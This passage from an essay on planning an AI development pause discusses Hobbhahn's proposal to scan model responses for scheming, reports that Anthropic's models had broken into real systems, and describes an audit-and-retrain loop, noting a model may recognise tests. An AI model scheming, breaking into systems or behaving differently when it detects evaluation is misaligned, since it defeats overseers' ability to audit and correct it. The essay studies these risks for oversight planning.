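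Hobbhahn also suggested analysing 100 million real model responses to see how often something like scheming occurs. Anthropic has since searched almost five times that many records, but only after its models had broken into real systems. In the autumn of 2026 it moved staff to alignment and gave METR access, which is closer to what he had in mind because it put people in place before any longer pause. He had noticed that a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay for the preparation, a weakness in his list that applies here too.

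#### What has to wait for the new model

Some steps can't begin until the model exists. In 2025 Anthropic described a loop for aligning an early powerful system. Researchers audit the model with many methods at once. If they see signs of misalignment, they quickly look for an approximate cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary, and try again with what they have learned. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or until it keeps failing in the same way and they have to change plans.

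A developer can write the auditing tools beforehand and practise with them on older models. But it can't know which faults the new model has, how far back in training they began, or whether the model recognises the tests. Each pass of auditing and retraining also needs the retrained model from the pass before. Extra people and agents would help most with the audits within a pass, which researchers can run in parallel.

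A late pause makes this harder, because the model the company will have to study differs more from any model it can practise on. The best substitute is the last model before the pause. If progress is fast, that model may be only weeks older than its successor, similar enough to be useful but too new for anyone to know it well.

A developer could rehearse the whole loop on a model it has already released, using the staff, chips and rules it would use in a sprint. Two or three passes would show how long each step takes, including delays that no plan mentions, such as the time spent finding the one person who can approve a retraining run.
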